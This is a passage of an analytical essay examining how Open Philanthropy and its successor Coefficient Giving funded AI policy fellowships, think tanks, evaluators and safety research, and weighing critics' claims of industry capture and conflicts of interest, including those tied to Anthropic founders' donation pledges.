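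That November, Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. This policy would stop a donor who asked for a particular bill, but it does little about a donor whose views are already well known, because that donor doesn't need to ask. Fellows and their hosts still chose what the fellows worked on, so Horizon had not adopted the rule Stretton wanted.

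The article establishes that the fellows had access, but not that this amounted to capture. It doesn't identify a clause that a fellow wrote or changed, and Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law. Anthropic didn't want the plan either. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had said in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Stretton also went too far in claiming that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress. A foundation was paying the fellows, though its main donor's money in the industry did create a real conflict of interest.

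In the article's most troubling episode, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, sent a licensing proposal in April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations set up by the founder of eBay. The proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members, and he asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. That month, RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study risks from advanced AI. RAND said that the draft was unfinished and that funders could not influence its work. That may be so, but a legislator who heard the idea from a staff member would have had trouble finding out where it came from.

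The sums were small compared with ordinary lobbying. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, described the fellowships as an attempt to sway officials quietly from the inside, but also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 23 times the first Horizon grant. The comparison slightly understates Horizon's access, because its fellows already work in the offices where lobbyists have to request meetings.

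Horizon argued in its defense that Congress had almost no technical staff, and that offices without any would depend on company lobbyists. It's a good argument, and even critics of the program accepted that the shortage was real. Founders Pledge, another charitable adviser, endorsed Horizon in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. By then, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, and everyone who had finished the program had stayed in policy or public service.

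The funder has always been open about hoping that such people would end up in government. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that philanthropy could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate. The experts could then "get hired by the regulators down the line". Karnofsky's Playbook had described the same route. Critics who call this route a mechanism of capture describe the plan accurately, but they disagree with Berger about whether the experts' views are sound.

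In late September 2023, allies of the ethics scholars, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Algorithmic Justice League, held a briefing on Capitol Hill about civil rights and existing AI systems. Raji thought this loose alliance was outmatched in money, influence and coordination. She was probably right about coordination, but the article gives no funding total for the foundations behind those groups, so it can't show whether she was right about money. Levine said Open Philanthropy funded many people in AI policy who did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

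### Costs for small developers

Open Philanthropy did answer the argument about compliance costs. Levine told Politico that rules aimed at frontier models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who were building less dangerous systems and need not be subject to the rules.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed. He thought any limit on who could work on "risky" AI would give the leading companies an advantage.

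Levine and Venkatasubramanian were talking about different competitors. A company that never intends to train a frontier model gains a little if only its larger rivals have to pay for tests. A company that hopes to train one someday faces a new obstacle, and under a licensing system it could be refused a license. The American laws of 2025 were much as Levine had described, with full duties only for the largest developers and no licenses. But he was defending rules in general when the proposal under discussion was licensing, and on licensing Venkatasubramanian had the stronger case.

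Levine's answer also leaves out open-weight models, whose developers object less to the cost of tests than to losing the right to publish. Open Philanthropy had taken a position on that subject in 2017, before the present argument started. OpenAI had launched with a promise to distribute AI broadly. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that broad distribution might reduce the risks or increase them, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse. It thought that OpenAI had since moved toward the second view.

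Some of the later grants are consistent with that doubt. Open Philanthropy paid two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, to study how to protect model weights and how to build controls into chips. Developers of closed models can directly use work on preventing weight theft, while it is of little use to developers who publish everything. But such work doesn't imply that nobody should publish weights, since a company can want to protect one model's weights while publishing another's.

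### Who paid for pause advocacy

Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy when he wrote *We're Not Ready*, in which he said he had no settled view on whether to prioritize advocating any particular policy. He did not want to be "even a small obstacle to big things happening" if many more people turned out to share his views than seemed to, and he worried that people might misread his lack of advocacy. The worry was reasonable because, unlike most people who stay out of a campaign, he helped run an organization whose grants decided which campaigns could hire staff.

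Muehlhauser expressed more alarm about superintelligence in public than most critics of the funder seem to realize. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to expect that anyone who built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He wanted those who believed it to say so "loudly and repeatedly", and he called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

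He still credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked out of public view for years. His examples of that progress included the government testing institutes, the draft European code, export controls on chips, and responsible scaling policies. He thought public argument was necessary but limited in what it could achieve while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. The European code has since become part of a working legal regime, but Anthropic has dropped the central promise of the first scaling policy.

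Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, explained the funder's choices more crudely, writing that Open Philanthropy had given her the runaround because it wanted Anthropic to win. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports her similar accusation that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and therefore does not fund her group. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder and includes no specific response from Coefficient.

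Muehlhauser had given a general explanation of Open Philanthropy's refusals after the 2024 American election. He wrote that people can't infer the reason from a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Often, he said, the project was good but Open Philanthropy was not the right organization to fund it. This may well be true of most refusals, but a group like Elmore's can't tell from it whether the funder objected to the goal of a pause or to the way the group was pursuing it.

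Other funders did support PauseAI US. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant, published on 12 May 2026, to raise public awareness and build support for not creating powerful AI until people know how to keep it safe. Elmore also named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. She denied that her group had trouble raising money, given its age, and thought that having several funders gave it more control over its mission than most charities in the field had.

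Tallinn doesn't fit her theory easily, since he too has invested in companies that are building advanced AI. According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he appoints other people to make the grant decisions for this reason. So a donor with a stake in AI companies can end up funding a campaign to stop them. Delegating these decisions may make that possible, and if so, the lesson for Coefficient would be to put more distance between its donor and its decisions. But one example on each side doesn't establish that, and Coefficient's staff could also have turned PauseAI US down because they thought mass campaigning would not work.

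The conduct of Open Philanthropy's other grantees is also evidence that it was not simply loyal to Anthropic. In late 2022 it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organized the November 2026 statement against Anthropic and whose sister organization sponsored SB 1047. Muehlhauser said that grantees regularly proposed policies that nearly all frontier companies opposed, and that criticism of those companies was too rare. He later posted a list of critical remarks by staff and grantees, but had to withdraw two names because Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication.

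There is better evidence that the donors' preferences shaped the field in another way. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI. Oliver Habryka argued that this discouraged people from working with conservatives at all, because other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy sent them. Muehlhauser replied that millions of dollars were available for such work but that promising applicants were lacking. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, particularly for AI governance, and Habryka agreed that the share there could be much lower.

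In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* conceded part of the point. It acknowledged that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures held a concentrated share of the field's funding, and asked others to correct the funder's blind spots. Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors projects two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures had declined some outstanding opportunities, such as conservative policy groups. The post doesn't mention campaigns for a pause.

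### Did evaluations take most of the field's resources?

Habryka made the largest claim about the resources that supporters had put into the standards-first strategy. In the discussion of Anthropic's new policy in February 2026, he argued that most of the AI safety field's resources had gone into organizations that test models and efforts to build company commitments on the tests. When someone objected that this ignored research on misalignment, such as Redwood Research's work, he said his sense was that these plans had taken up around 60% of talent and funding.

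Karnofsky objected that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and had always attracted more resources, that evaluations were useful for many other purposes, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Another participant noted that METR and Apollo Research, the two testing groups Habryka had named, had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka accepted that METR had worked on evaluations first, but remembered the case for scaling policies as central when people were deciding whether to join or fund the two groups.

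A METR employee and a critic then disagreed about whether METR had drawn people away from other technical safety work. The employee said that only two or three of METR's current staff had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. The critic went down the staff list and named 14 people who had been around the field for years and would probably have found other work in it. The employee answered case by case that some had come straight from university and others had worked on policy or made grants. The two counts can both be right, because METR took few people away from existing technical jobs but may have hired people who would otherwise have filled such jobs later.

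Only the dispute over Anthropic led someone to revise a number. Habryka estimated that almost half of the field's safety talent worked there, and said that most of the company's safety efforts in 2024 and 2025 had been oriented around its scaling policy. Karnofsky said this did not sound "remotely right". He said the policy had given much of the work an organizing framework, but the work would have made sense without it. Habryka agreed that he had overstated the policy's share, and lowered his estimate to something like 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

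Habryka's 60% estimate is hard to reconcile with his estimate of 15–20% for Anthropic. If half of the field's talent is at Anthropic, and the policy drove 15–20% of the work there, Anthropic adds 7.5 to 10 percentage points to the field's total. To reach 60%, the other half would have to add at least 50 points, which means everybody in it. He hasn't strictly contradicted himself, because he seems to have left the companies' own laboratories out of at least part of his first comparison, and he was counting money as well as people. But if his other estimates are about right, 60% is too high for the share of talent across the whole field.

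Grant records partly show where the money went. The table lists some of the largest grants by Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving, with grants to MIRI for comparison. The recent figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Recipient | Year | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over 3 years | General support and a board seat |
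| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over 3 years | General support |
| CSET, Georgetown University | 2019, 2021 | $55 million, then $42 million | Research on technology policy |
| RAND | 2023 | $5.5 million and $10 million | AI risk, and biosecurity |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70 million for 2 years | Keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million for 3 years | Benchmarks and data on AI progress |
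| Resolution | 2026 | $160 million | Alignment research |

Epoch AI's grant is the only one of these that is mainly for measuring what models can do, and Epoch does not write company policies. The table lists prominent grants, not a sample, and the three largest recent ones came after the period Habryka was describing. Open Philanthropy also paid for tests. It takes credit for supporting Cybench and LAB-Bench, which measure skills relevant to hacking and biology. Testers use both before companies release new models. Muehlhauser said most of his team's money had gone into developing talent and basic knowledge, and much less into advocating particular interventions.

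The funder made one admission that supports Habryka. It wrote in 2025 that it had been slow to recognize how much more useful technical safety research was becoming and was now trying to catch up. Technical work therefore probably got too little money in the years when scaling policies were fashionable, but the record doesn't show that the missing money went to evaluations.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million that August alone, more than in all of 2025. It attributed the increase to shorter expected timelines for transformative AI and the prospect of new donors. It did not present the increase as an answer to critics of scaling policies, although the largest grant went to the kind of research that some of them had wanted.

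The same money also goes to organizations that outsiders rely on to judge the dispute. CSET, which judged the European code's safety chapter demanding, got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy as of 2023. Epoch AI produced one of the main estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The funding alone doesn't make either finding suspect. It matters more for CSET's, because a judgment about whether a code is strict enough is harder to check than the gap between open and closed models, which anyone with the benchmark scores can recalculate.

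### The coming money from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give far more to the field than Moskovitz has. All seven founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion, based on an estimate that each founder held 1.8% of the company. With the same stake, at the $1.5 trillion valuation of November's share sale, each pledge would be worth about $21.6 billion, and all seven about $151 billion. New shares will have reduced the founders' percentages, and the pledges are not legally enforceable.

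Berger told Smith "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said he had basically no idea how much these donors would give. In a commentary on the interview, TNW argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. That overstates the dependence so far, because most of what Coefficient has given away came from a Facebook fortune. It would be a fair description if the field depended on Anthropic shares for funding. A fall in the share price would then cut the budgets of Anthropic's critics and evaluators just when investors were losing confidence in the company.

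Anthropic's policy makes the problem more pressing because its third version calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it had been stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI takes money from large AI developers. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI, two of Anthropic's harshest critics, had no published policy on gifts from employees of frontier companies.

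METR's rule works when METR knows who the donor is. Coefficient now invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join funds it manages for several donors. If Anthropic employees join, an evaluator could accept a grant from such a fund without knowing how much of the money came from employees of the company it was about to review.
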